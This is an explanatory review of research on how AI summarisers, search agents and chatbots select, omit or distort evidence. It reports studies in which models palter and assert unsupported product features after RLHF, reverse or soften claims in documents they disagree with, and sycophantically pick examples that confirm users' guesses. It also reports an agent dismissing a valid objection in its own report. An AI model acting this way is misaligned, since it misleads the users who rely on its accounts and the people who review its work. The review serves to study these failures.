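The test's main weakness is that it hardly requires selection. The six facts come to about sixty words, so even a short summary can include them all. This is like an urn game in which the selector has six balls and may show all six. In the urn game, selection did the most damage when the selector could show only a few balls from a large pool. A selection score near zero is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a forty-page report.

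The models left out few facts, but these omissions hint at what might happen if they had less space. Under the neutral instruction, the models together left out 40 of 5,760 favourable facts and 23 of 5,760 adverse ones. When given an employer's aim, they left out 66 favourable facts and 85 adverse ones.

The choice of models is another limitation. Eight of the twelve configurations use open models from 2024 and 2025, and none uses a model from Anthropic or Google.

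### Cutting a research paper to a paragraph

A summary of a research paper has to leave out most of the paper, possibly including the details that limit its conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

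Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can turn a statement about particular people into a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective". It can change the past tense to the present, as if a result from one sample held everywhere. Or it can turn a finding into a recommendation.

One trial, for example, found that weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The paper specified two doses, described the patients' other treatments and reported that the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Much of the difference is omission, but the resulting claim is stronger than the paper's quoted conclusion supports. Omitting a qualifier rather than a whole fact can make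 a true statement false.

The table shows the share of the 100 medical abstracts, and of the models' summaries of them, that contain at least one broad conclusion. Some models received two requests, a plain one and one with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
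| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of an elephant think of one. A lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, made broad conclusions less common.

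They recommend Claude for summarising research because no Claude version's summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts. But the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest version tested, is almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's. Claude's result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance and ChatGPT's just past it, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks much less safe than its predecessors.

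The definition of a broad conclusion is also strict. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts, though many readers would not notice the difference. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the broader claims went beyond the text, not whether they were justified.

The study's human baseline was a set of summaries of the 100 medical articles that experts had already written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. However, the experts know the field and write for other specialists, so a university press office might overgeneralise more often than they did.

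All ten models date from early 2025 or before. Studies from 2026 examined related problems but did not repeat the test. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests one reason for the broad summaries. Two leading models interpreted unquantified claims such as "parental warmth is protective" differently from scientists, so a model may interpret such a claim more broadly than its authors meant and summarize it that way.

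*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) compared a model's readings of different parts of the same paper. In some fields, the model judged the main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section, where authors usually put their doubts. The study tested one model and a small set of journals. But AI systems often cannot get past a paywall, and if they read only the abstract, even a faithful summary of it will omit whatever the authors left out.

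*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared AI models' and human experts' answers to questions about papers on microbes and cancer. It counted omissions separately from inventions and distortions. Most omissions were minor, but on questions about methods the models often failed to consider the sample size, the country where the study took place or possible errors in the paper. A student needs this information to judge how far a result applies.

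The models, which included versions of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 Nano, tended to omit the same information, so asking a second model to check the first may reveal little. Larger models did not do better, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most omissions and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had the fewest. The models also sometimes noted important limitations that the experts had missed.

### Care records that differ only by gender

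A selection rule can depend on things that should make no difference. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) started with 617 descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers in London. He had a language model copy each one and change only the gender, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" with the same illnesses and flat. Four models then summarised both versions at six different lengths, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the models.

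Summaries by Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, showed no differences between men and women on any measure. Summaries by Google's Gemma, also from 2024, used more terms about physical health for men (15,065) than for women (14,391), and more terms about mental health for men (3,623) than for women (3,351). Two models from 2019 also showed some differences.

In one case, Gemma wrote that the man went to hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". The woman's summary mentioned the fall and "subsequent health complications". Gemma described men as having a "complex medical history" and women as having just a medical history, and it more often described women than men as coping "despite" their problems.

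Gemma could have invented illnesses for the men instead of omitting them for the women. To test this, Rickman looked for cases where any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in the record. He found 18 across all four models, out of nearly 1.6 million possible cases, and 11 of them concerned women. The difference therefore came mostly from omission.

The average effect is small, about one extra physical health term for men in every five or six summaries. But councils allocate care according to need, and a care manager who reads only the woman's summary cannot tell that a man with the same record would have got a fuller one.

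The records were at most 500 words long, so the results may differ for files that cover decades. Rickman did not compare the models with social workers summarising the same records, so the study doesn't show whether people would have been fairer. The difference between Llama 3 and Gemma shows that this bias is avoidable.

### What hospital summaries leave out

Hospitals are good places to test summaries because each summary can be checked against the patient's chart, and a doctor has often written a summary of the same chart. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of newborn intensive care, sorts errors in both clinicians' and AI summaries into three types. An omission leaves out something in the chart, an unsupported assertion adds something that is not there, and a contradiction conflicts with the chart.

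In April 2025, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries, the documents that tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. They did not know which summaries a doctor had written and which came from a language model. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports these typical scores out of five:

| | Doctor | Language model |
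|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Correctness | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The model's summaries were about as accurate as the doctors' but left out more. The total scores did not differ, because the model's higher scores for brevity offset its lower scores for completeness, so a hospital that looked only at the total would have missed the additional omissions. The clinicians seemed to notice a difference, since both reviewers trusted 96% of the doctors' summaries and 85% of the model's.

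In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, reviewers read a model's summaries of phone calls in which one doctor handed over a patient to another. Here too, they noted few plain errors but more cases in which the summary lacked useful test results, history or examination findings. They also praised the model for leaving out parts of the conversation that didn't matter.

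The details the model invented were often inferences. In one call, a doctor mentioned confusion and a history of cirrhosis, and the model added a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure. The inference was sensible, but no one on the call had made it. The model also sometimes made the simple error of recording a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it.

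Not every study finds that models mainly omit information. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 visits and found that the models were liable to invent information as well as omit it, though the typical error had little potential for harm.

People also add unsupported content to summaries. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports such content in 40.6% of plain-language cancer research summaries written by human experts and 9.6% of AI-generated scientific summaries. This isn't a fair comparison, because the figures come from different collections of texts and the human writers were probably adding explanations for patients.

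### When the assistant chooses its own sources

In these tests, researchers gave the models their source text. AI assistants that answer questions usually search for sources themselves, which gives them another chance to select evidence and makes omissions harder to count.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), is one of the largest studies of how AI assistants answer news questions. For the study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and their journalists graded more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025. The EBU and BBC reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problems were with sources, as when an assistant attributed a false claim to a broadcaster. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared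 with less than 25% for each of the other three.

According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the BBC had found significant problems in 51% of answers to its own questions earlier that year, compared with 37% this time. The overall figure of 45% includes errors of every kind, so it does not measure one-sidedness. The journalists graded only AI answers, so there is no comparable figure for articles by people. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists undue sensitivity to a question's wording, including sycophancy, among the assistants' faults.

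*Deep research* agents search in several rounds and write a long report with citations. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested such agents with debate questions worded to favour one side. A language model split each answer into statements and labelled them as for, against or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for and one against.

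This test is easy to pass, since one sentence for the other side would be enough. Yet GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the questions, You.com's to 63.1% and Copilot's to 94.8%. Answers from deep research modes were less overconfident than those from ordinary AI search, but still one-sided.

These rates don't measure how often the agents mislead, because nearly all the evidence on some questions may point one way, and an honest answer would then look one-sided. The leading questions may also have drawn agreement from a sycophantic model that would have given a more balanced answer to a neutral question. The models in JANUS almost always mentioned both sides when the researchers supplied facts on both, whereas the agents in *DeepTRACE*, which had to find the facts themselves, often mentioned only one. The models and tasks were different, but this suggests that much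 of the selection happens during the search.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also checked whether the sources that the agent listed supported each statement. For Perplexity's deep research mode, the listed sources did not support 97.5% of the relevant statements. The exact figure is uncertain because the automated checker agreed only moderately with human raters about whether statements were supported.

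### How a search drifts

A report can cite every source correctly and still rest on an unrepresentative sample of the available evidence. If the first document an agent reads supports a claim, the agent may search for and open similar documents, then stop before it finds the counterevidence. The essay writers who stopped watching the videos about Mark once they had enough material did much the same.

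In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this drift by having models search a fixed pool of studies. They took 200 questions from medical reviews, each with about 16 candidate studies, and scored every study from −1 to 1 by which way its evidence pointed. Two open models then searched for four rounds. The researchers compared the average score of the studies the models read with the average of the whole pool.

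The mean difference between the two averages was 0.17. When the search results listed supporting studies first instead of opposing ones, the average of the studies read changed by 0.24. Some of this is chance, since anyone who reads a few studies out of sixteen will get an uneven sample. In another comparison in the paper, the two orders differed by only about 0.04 before correction, so the systematic effect on these questions may be modest.

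An auditor can partly correct for the drift by giving less weight to documents that the agent was likely to open. The pupil who divided her teacher's findings by 0.9 and 0.5 used the same idea. The method begins with a prediction of every document's score, then adjusts it using the documents that the agent actually read:

estimate = average predicted score + average over rounds of [(actual score − predicted score) / (N × p)]

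Here N is the number of documents in the pool and p is the chance that the agent would pick that document in that round. With 16 documents and a random choice, p is 1/16, N × p is 1, and the prediction error has a weight of 1. If the agent instead had a 1/2 chance of picking the document, N × p would be 8 and the error would have a weight of 1/8. The full version also accounts for the chance that the agent would have stopped before that round.

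On the medical questions, this raw formula did slightly worse than no correction, with an average error of 0.19. A single unlikely choice can carry very large weight when an agent reads so few documents. Xiao and colleagues therefore moved the result part of the way back towards the prediction, which reduced the error to 0.16. A similar method cut the error by 60% with a publicly available research agent and questions about contested claims.

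Auditors can use this method only if they know the full pool and the probability of each choice. Someone who receives a finished report knows neither. The pool average also gives weak and strong studies the same weight, so it may not match the true answer to the question.

An agent can also read the right evidence and still report it unfairly. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running DeepSeek v4 Pro that tested a hypothesis on data it had generated itself. The agent reported that the hypothesis was refuted because no model had scored above 85%. It raised the right objection, that the artificial data might be harder than real data, but dismissed it with three irrelevant arguments. In an earlier run with a much stronger signal in the data, the score had been 100%. Readers who saw the objection in the report might reasonably have assumed that the agent had dealt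 with it, though this is a single case, chosen to illustrate a type of failure.

Another AI system may not reliably catch such problems. Some fact-checking tests let the checker answer that the evidence conflicts or is cherry-picked, instead of forcing a choice between true and false. According to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), language models acting as judges give these verdicts less often than they should and tend to choose true or false. Letting three models vote made the problem worse, perhaps because all three leaned the same way.

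## How training shapes what an AI system selects

Suppose the insulation company publishes its five success stories but not its customer survey. Dozens of home-improvement websites repeat the stories. An AI developer trains a language model on these websites and much of the rest of the internet. It then trains the model further using ratings from people who like encouraging answers. A hardware shop installs the model as a sales assistant and tells it to promote insulation. When a customer asks whether insulation is worth the money, the model describes a household that halved its bills.

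This answer could have resulted from what people wrote and the developer collected, how often each item recurs in the collection, the ratings, or the shop's instruction. Each cause calls for a different remedy. The shop can change its instruction in a minute, but that won't give the system the findings of a survey the company never published.

### What people write and developers collect

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, called its *corpus*. Others have already selected much of what this text contains, and governments are among the most powerful of these selectors.

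In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts articles that newspapers print. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these articles, and others from an official app, with the Chinese part of a public web corpus. Of the Chinese documents, 3.1 million, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with the articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have collected most of this text.

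The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Unscripted state-controlled news and random Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

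Companies don't publish the training data for their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of what it contains. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. When the questions were not about China, the figure was about 50%.

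A further study of 37 countries found that where the press was less free, commercial models tended to give more pro-government answers in the country's own language than in English. This is only a correlation, and people who write in a country's language may simply think better of its government. Waight and colleagues argue that media control still best explains their results as a whole.

They measured how favourable the answers were, not whether the answers were true, so the slant could come from false claims, loaded wording or missing facts. Censorship accounts for some of the missing facts. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) points out that Russian law suppresses one side of topics such as LGBT rights, so Russian web pages on them mostly reflect the state's position. The model's developer therefore filtered its Russian training text. Filtering can remove propaganda but can't add the articles that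 people were afraid to write. It may also leave little text in some languages. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

### How often an item recurs

A model is more likely to reproduce something that appears many times in its training data. Research papers are a good place to look for this effect because each citation adds another copy of the paper's title to that data.

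*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references that ten models had produced. The real papers among them had a median of between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in the same fields had 50 to 100. This gap may partly arise because models garble the details of obscure papers, which would then not count as real. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes similar experiments by Algaba and colleagues, in which models strongly favoured papers that were already highly cited. A student given a reading list of these real papers would get accurate references, but the selection would be skewed towards highly cited work.

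Fame may not fully explain which papers a model cites. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 120 real papers on one machine learning topic, replaced the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then wrote short pieces, each citing at most ten papers from a random set of thirty. The twelve papers that each model cited most received 23% to 30% of its citations, compared with 15.6% if it had chosen at random. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although every paper appeared in about thirty of its sets.

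The models largely favoured the same papers, so combining them would not help much. Even the best mixture kept 55% of the excess concentration. Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no comparable preference, though one expert completed 41 of the group's 53 sets. Alemohammad and colleagues do not determine whether the models learned from their training data which papers researchers cite, or whether they all favour abstracts that look citable.

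Without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the thirty papers and showed no measurable favouritism. Their preference affected their citations only when they had to leave papers out. This is another reason to doubt that the near-zero selection scores in JANUS would hold for longer documents.

### False posts and the claims they leave behind

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) studied falsehood rather than selection. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 for allegedly lighting fires on purpose.

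The researchers trained copies of one model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, and then asked them for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Of the 36 answers from copies trained on the false posts, 15 contained claims of arson arrests, compared with 3 from copies trained on the corrected posts and 1 from copies trained on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 included the figure of 183.

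Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that said 24 people were arrested for arson led to arrest claims in 58% of answers, compared with 67% for passages that said 183. Passages that described charges instead led to no arrest claims, whichever number they gave. Someone who checked the model's answers only for the false number would therefore miss many of the false arrest claims.

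A false belief may also have less effect on decisions than on direct answers. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. Tian and Rizoiu also asked each model yes-or-no questions and used a fixed rule to turn its answers into a choice among eight cities. The training raised the share of choices for the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

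### Training on approval

After a model has learned from its corpus, developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters score the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to give more answers like those that score well. A rater who sees only the answer can't mark it down for a drawback that the model had information about but left out.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this training on two small open models acting as shopping assistants. The model saw a table of features for three products, while the customer saw only the prices and asked about one feature. After RLHF aimed at user satisfaction, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, and paltering rose by 57.8%. Paltering also rose by 7.9% in conversations with 100 kinds of AI adviser and by 4.1% on political questions. Liang and colleagues do not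 say whether these increases are relative or in percentage points.

In one example, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter and asks for the cheapest. Before RLHF, the model named the two machines with this filter and gave the cheaper one's price, $302. After RLHF, it recommended a $268 machine as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that its table did not specify that machine's filter. The researchers classify this as paltering. But the model also called the machine popular with customers, a claim its table did not support.

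The same training also made plain falsehoods more common. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the model's table gave for the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product does not have it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each fault reduced the value customers got from their choices, with the other faults held constant. The loss linked to paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 units after RLHF, while the loss linked to unverified claims barely changed (0.58 before, 0.53 after). By this estimate, paltering became the most harmful of the four faults they studied.

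These results depend on another language model's judgement of what counts as paltering. When ten people judged each of thirty answers, they agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance. The model matched the majority 70% of the time, and every time when at least eight of the ten agreed. The two shopping assistants are also much weaker than current systems, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

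The problem may be mainly that ratings are collected too early. *RLHS* (2025), the earlier paper that the two models came from, proposes showing raters a simulated outcome before they score an answer. In its experiments, users got better results than with ordinary RLHF, and their satisfaction stayed high.

### Changing what a source claims

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied how a model summarises a document it disagrees with. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that read like reports of large studies. In each pair, one document made a claim that models accept and the other made a conflicting claim. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the document's claim as written, even with a separate disclaimer.

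All 22 model versions the researchers tested were less faithful to documents that conflicted with the models' own positions, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. They could compare several stages of training for Tulu 3 70B, an open model. The gap was 4.2 points after the model had learned from example answers and 31.2 points after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of answers marked as better and worse. On safety topics such as health misinformation, the share of summaries that reversed the document's claim without warning rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

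DPO is only part of the cause. In a smaller model that Zahraei and colleagues trained themselves, learning from examples produced a gap of 9.7 points and DPO added 12.1. The experiment can't separate the effect of the DPO method from the effect of the preferences it used. When the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs so that faithful summaries counted as better, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

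Some of the unfaithful answers were refusals rather than silent changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on the safety documents it refused to summarise 46.6% of the time and reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. When a model refuses, the reader at least knows that something is missing. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models reversed the claim in 2 of 4,592 answers. When they changed a claim, they usually softened it.

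This failure differs from choosing among true facts because the model misstates what the document says. When it turns a false health claim into its opposite, the reader may gain a true belief about health, but a researcher studying misinformation, or a doctor who needs to know what a patient reported, would be misled.

### The instruction at the time of use

JANUS showed that telling a model its employer's aim is enough to change how it words and orders the facts. Liang and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B paltered in none of its answers to political questions when the prompt included no political viewpoint, but in 19% when they added a left- or right-leaning one. Asking models to write out their reasoning first also increased paltering.

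Users can influence the selection without realising it. When someone asks about Chinese politics in Chinese, the system draws more heavily on the Chinese part of the corpus and is likely to give a more favourable answer than it would in English.

Instructions can also reduce a skew, but not reliably. Zahraei and colleagues explicitly told fifteen models to report each document faithfully. The median improvement was 8.8 points, but five models got worse. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported a claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. The instruction banned added judgement, which ruled out this honest approach, and the model's faithfulness on sensitive social topics fell by 26.3 points.

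### Comparison with a teaching tradition

Like the last lecturer in a long line of teachers, a model learns only from the material that reached it, and it may inherit a skew that nobody intended. Waight and colleagues think that governments have so far influenced AI systems mostly by accident, but they worry that this will change. Models from rival companies also favour the same research papers, so their answers may not be independent of one another.

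But researchers can study a model in ways that they can't study a lecturer. They can search its training corpus, if the developer makes it available, whereas nobody can list everything a psychology lecturer read as a student. They can also train copies of a model on different versions of the same posts, as Tian and Rizoiu did, to see which wording causes the model to make a claim.

An audit of the corpus can still find only what the corpus contains. It would find the five insulation stories and every website that repeated them, but not the company's survey.

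Retraining doesn't always undo the damage either. In one version of the capitals experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced true statements with false ones and later trained the model on the true ones. The retrained model preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its answers led to the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Copies never trained on the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training. The score was 82.7% when the false statements had originally appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. These figures come from a single model, but they suggest developers should check more than whether a retrained model can answer the question correctly.

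### AI summaries as training data

Developers may train later models on published AI summaries. If a summary leaves out a caveat, the training data gains another copy of the finding but not of the caveat. The data may still include the original paper, but there could be fifty such summaries of it. If this happened over several generations of models, the omissions could compound, as they do between teachers and pupils.

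Alemohammad and colleagues tested part of this process by adding model-written papers to the set that the models could cite. By the twelfth round, the original papers made up 8% of the set but received 15.6% of the citations. The models still favoured the originals, but concentrated on a few of them. Because the researchers did not retrain the models on the new papers, the experiment shows how AI-written papers affect which papers get cited, but not how a skew passes from one model to the next.

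In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained models on earlier models' output. Rare material from the original data gradually disappeared, though keeping some of the original data reduced the damage. A contrary result or limitation that few people mention might disappear in the same way. But the experiment tested generated data in general, not whether one-sided summaries make later models more one-sided.

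### Whether a model knows that its selection misleads

Liang and colleagues report that Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu hold that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense, and define AI bullshit by what the system's designers intend. Liang and colleagues prefer to attribute an "effective intent" to the system, based on the outcomes it prioritises. On their view, if an AI sales assistant omits drawbacks when this will raise its rating and mentions them when it won't, it is reasonable to say that the assistant aims at a high rating.

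However, a system can aim at a high rating without aiming to mislead. A stricter account of paltering requires the system to represent the relevant beliefs. To palter about a vacuum cleaner, it would have to represent both that the filter is unspecified and that the customer will assume the machine has the right one.

Liang and colleagues tried to measure beliefs about the product. They asked the model separately whether the product had the feature and used the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. They then compared these beliefs with what it told customers:

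Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is 0 when the claims match the beliefs perfectly or, as with a consistent liar, reverse them perfectly, and 1 when the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29, and the models' claims changed more than their beliefs did. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, not just more confused about it.

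The measure has limits, some of them acknowledged in the paper. The "belief" it uses is only the model's answer to another question. A higher index shows that the model's claims depend less on its beliefs, which is closer to indifference than to an intention to mislead.

Zahraei and colleagues found that the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, differed consistently between documents it agreed with and documents it disagreed with. Adjusting that activity raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93%. The model therefore registers something about the conflict that affects what it writes. Its written reasoning might not reveal this, though. When GPT-4o changed a document's claim, its reasoning usually discussed structure or style and never mentioned whether the claim was true.

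None of these tests covers what the model represents about the reader. Researchers could investigate this by varying what the reader can see. If an assistant mentions a noisy motor only to customers who have the specification sheet, its selection depends on what they could find out. That would be better evidence of an aim to mislead, although the model could also have learned this pattern as a habit.

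On the functional account of deception, a habit of omitting evidence is deceptive if it exists because it misleads. The habit meets that test if raters rewarded omissions because they were fooled, much like the insulation script that stayed in use because it produced sales. If raters just liked cheerful answers, misleading people is a side effect. The *RLHS* experiments give some support to the first explanation, because training produced more useful answers when raters saw an outcome before scoring the answers.

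### What developers' rules forbid

Developers' written rules against deception mostly follow the traditional account and refer to intention. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 counts as deception any false impression that Claude intentionally creates through technically true statements or selective framing. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibit them from misleading users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the users' understanding. These versions also prohibit models from using selective emphasis to steer users towards the models' own agenda.

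Read literally, these rules don't cover a model that repeats five insulation stories because its corpus contained no others. But under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also volunteer relevant information and give balanced information on contested questions, and a model can unintentionally fail to do either.

Under the constitution, one-sided writing that the user has asked for, such as a persuasive essay, is not dishonest, because Claude is not sincerely asserting its own view. The user knows that the essay leaves out the other side, but someone she forwards it to may not.

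## Experiments on readers of evidence selected by AI

When the customer asks the hardware shop's assistant about insulation, she hears about one household that halved its bills. She might buy the insulation, or she might wonder about everyone else. Measuring what an AI system leaves out doesn't show how she will respond, so researchers have also run experiments on readers, including both people and AI systems that interpret what they read for somebody else.

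### A chatbot that picks examples to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who tells a chatbot her best guess about something and hopes for more evidence. The chatbot gives her an example of the kind she would expect if her guess were right. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that her guess did not influence the example. This can mislead her even if she has no wish to be proved right.

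In an example with invented numbers, 80% of households save money if insulation pays for itself, and 20% do if it doesn't. A thousand customers each think there is a 60% chance that it pays. If they guess in proportion to this belief, 600 will tell the chatbot that it pays and 400 that it doesn't. The chatbot then describes a household that saved money to 480 people in the first group (80%) and 80 in the second (20%).

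These 560 customers become 86% confident that insulation pays. The remaining 440 hear about a household that saved nothing, and their confidence falls to 27%. Average confidence stays at 60% whether or not insulation pays.

The same thing happens with any numbers. Let P(h) be the user's confidence in a hypothesis *h* before she sees an example *d*, and let *g* stand for each guess she might state. Her average confidence in *h* afterwards is

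Σ_d { P(d | h) × P(h) / [Σ_g P(d | g) × P(g)] } × [Σ_g P(d | g) × P(g)]

The part in curly brackets is Bayes' rule. The part after it is the chance that the chatbot shows her *d*, since she states each guess *g* with probability P(g) and the chatbot then picks *d* with probability P(d | g). The two sums in square brackets are identical, so they cancel, leaving P(h) multiplied by the sum of P(d | h) over all possible examples. That sum is 1, so her average confidence is still P(h). An impartial chatbot would show *d* as often as it occurs in reality, so the sums would differ and users would gradually move towards the truth.

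Although the average doesn't change, individual customers grow more certain. If the conversations continue, about 600 of the thousand will become nearly sure that insulation pays and about 400 nearly sure that it doesn't, whatever the facts are. Chandra and colleagues' simulated users, who started undecided, split in half in a similar way when the bot could invent facts.

The chatbot in this argument may also be inventing examples, because it draws them from what the guess predicts rather than from real households. Batista and Griffiths's experiment came closer to pure selection.

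### Three numbers and a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants had to work out a rule for sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then gave them another set, and they guessed and rated again. After three rounds, they had seen only two sets from the chatbot.

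The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who sees 2-4-6 may well guess a narrower rule, such as "goes up by two". The researchers told one version of the chatbot to pick sets that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule, such as 8-10-12. Another version picked sets that fitted the rule but contradicted the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third used a fixed list of random even numbers.

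| How the chatbot chose sets | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as people who used the unmodified chatbot. People did about as well with the unmodified chatbot as with the one that had to confirm their guesses, so GPT-5.1 seems to have chosen examples that fit their guesses without being asked. The researchers told another version to praise participants but didn't tell it how to choose sets, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule.

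People's success at finding the rule did not differ significantly between the confirming and contradicting chatbots, so the experiment doesn't establish that contradiction helped. The difference in confidence was much clearer. Among people who never found the rule, those with the confirming chatbot became 10.5 points more confident in their wrong answer, and those with the contradicting chatbot became 15.8 points less confident.

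One possible reason is that a set that contradicts one wrong guess can suggest another. The set 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "goes up in equal steps". A random set such as 40-6-18 would rule out both.

Among people shown random sets, 16% dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those with the confirming chatbot. If the people who left were the most confused, the random group's success rate of 29.5% is too high, but counting them all as failures would only reduce it to roughly 25%.

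The task took about five minutes, and participants had no strong feelings about the answer. People with political opinions might resist contrary examples more, or a chatbot might try harder to avoid offending them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on political topics, with 3,285 people and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. The change in attitudes came from the one-sided presentation of facts, whereas validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. If that finding holds, removing the flattery from a chatbot would not be enough to prevent the change in attitudes.

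Using a chatbot can still leave people better informed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), ordinary AI use made people more accurate on objective tasks and made their choices less polarised, apparently because the AI gave them information they lacked. Even a skewed selection of facts may be an improvement for someone who knew very little.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory with accurate facts

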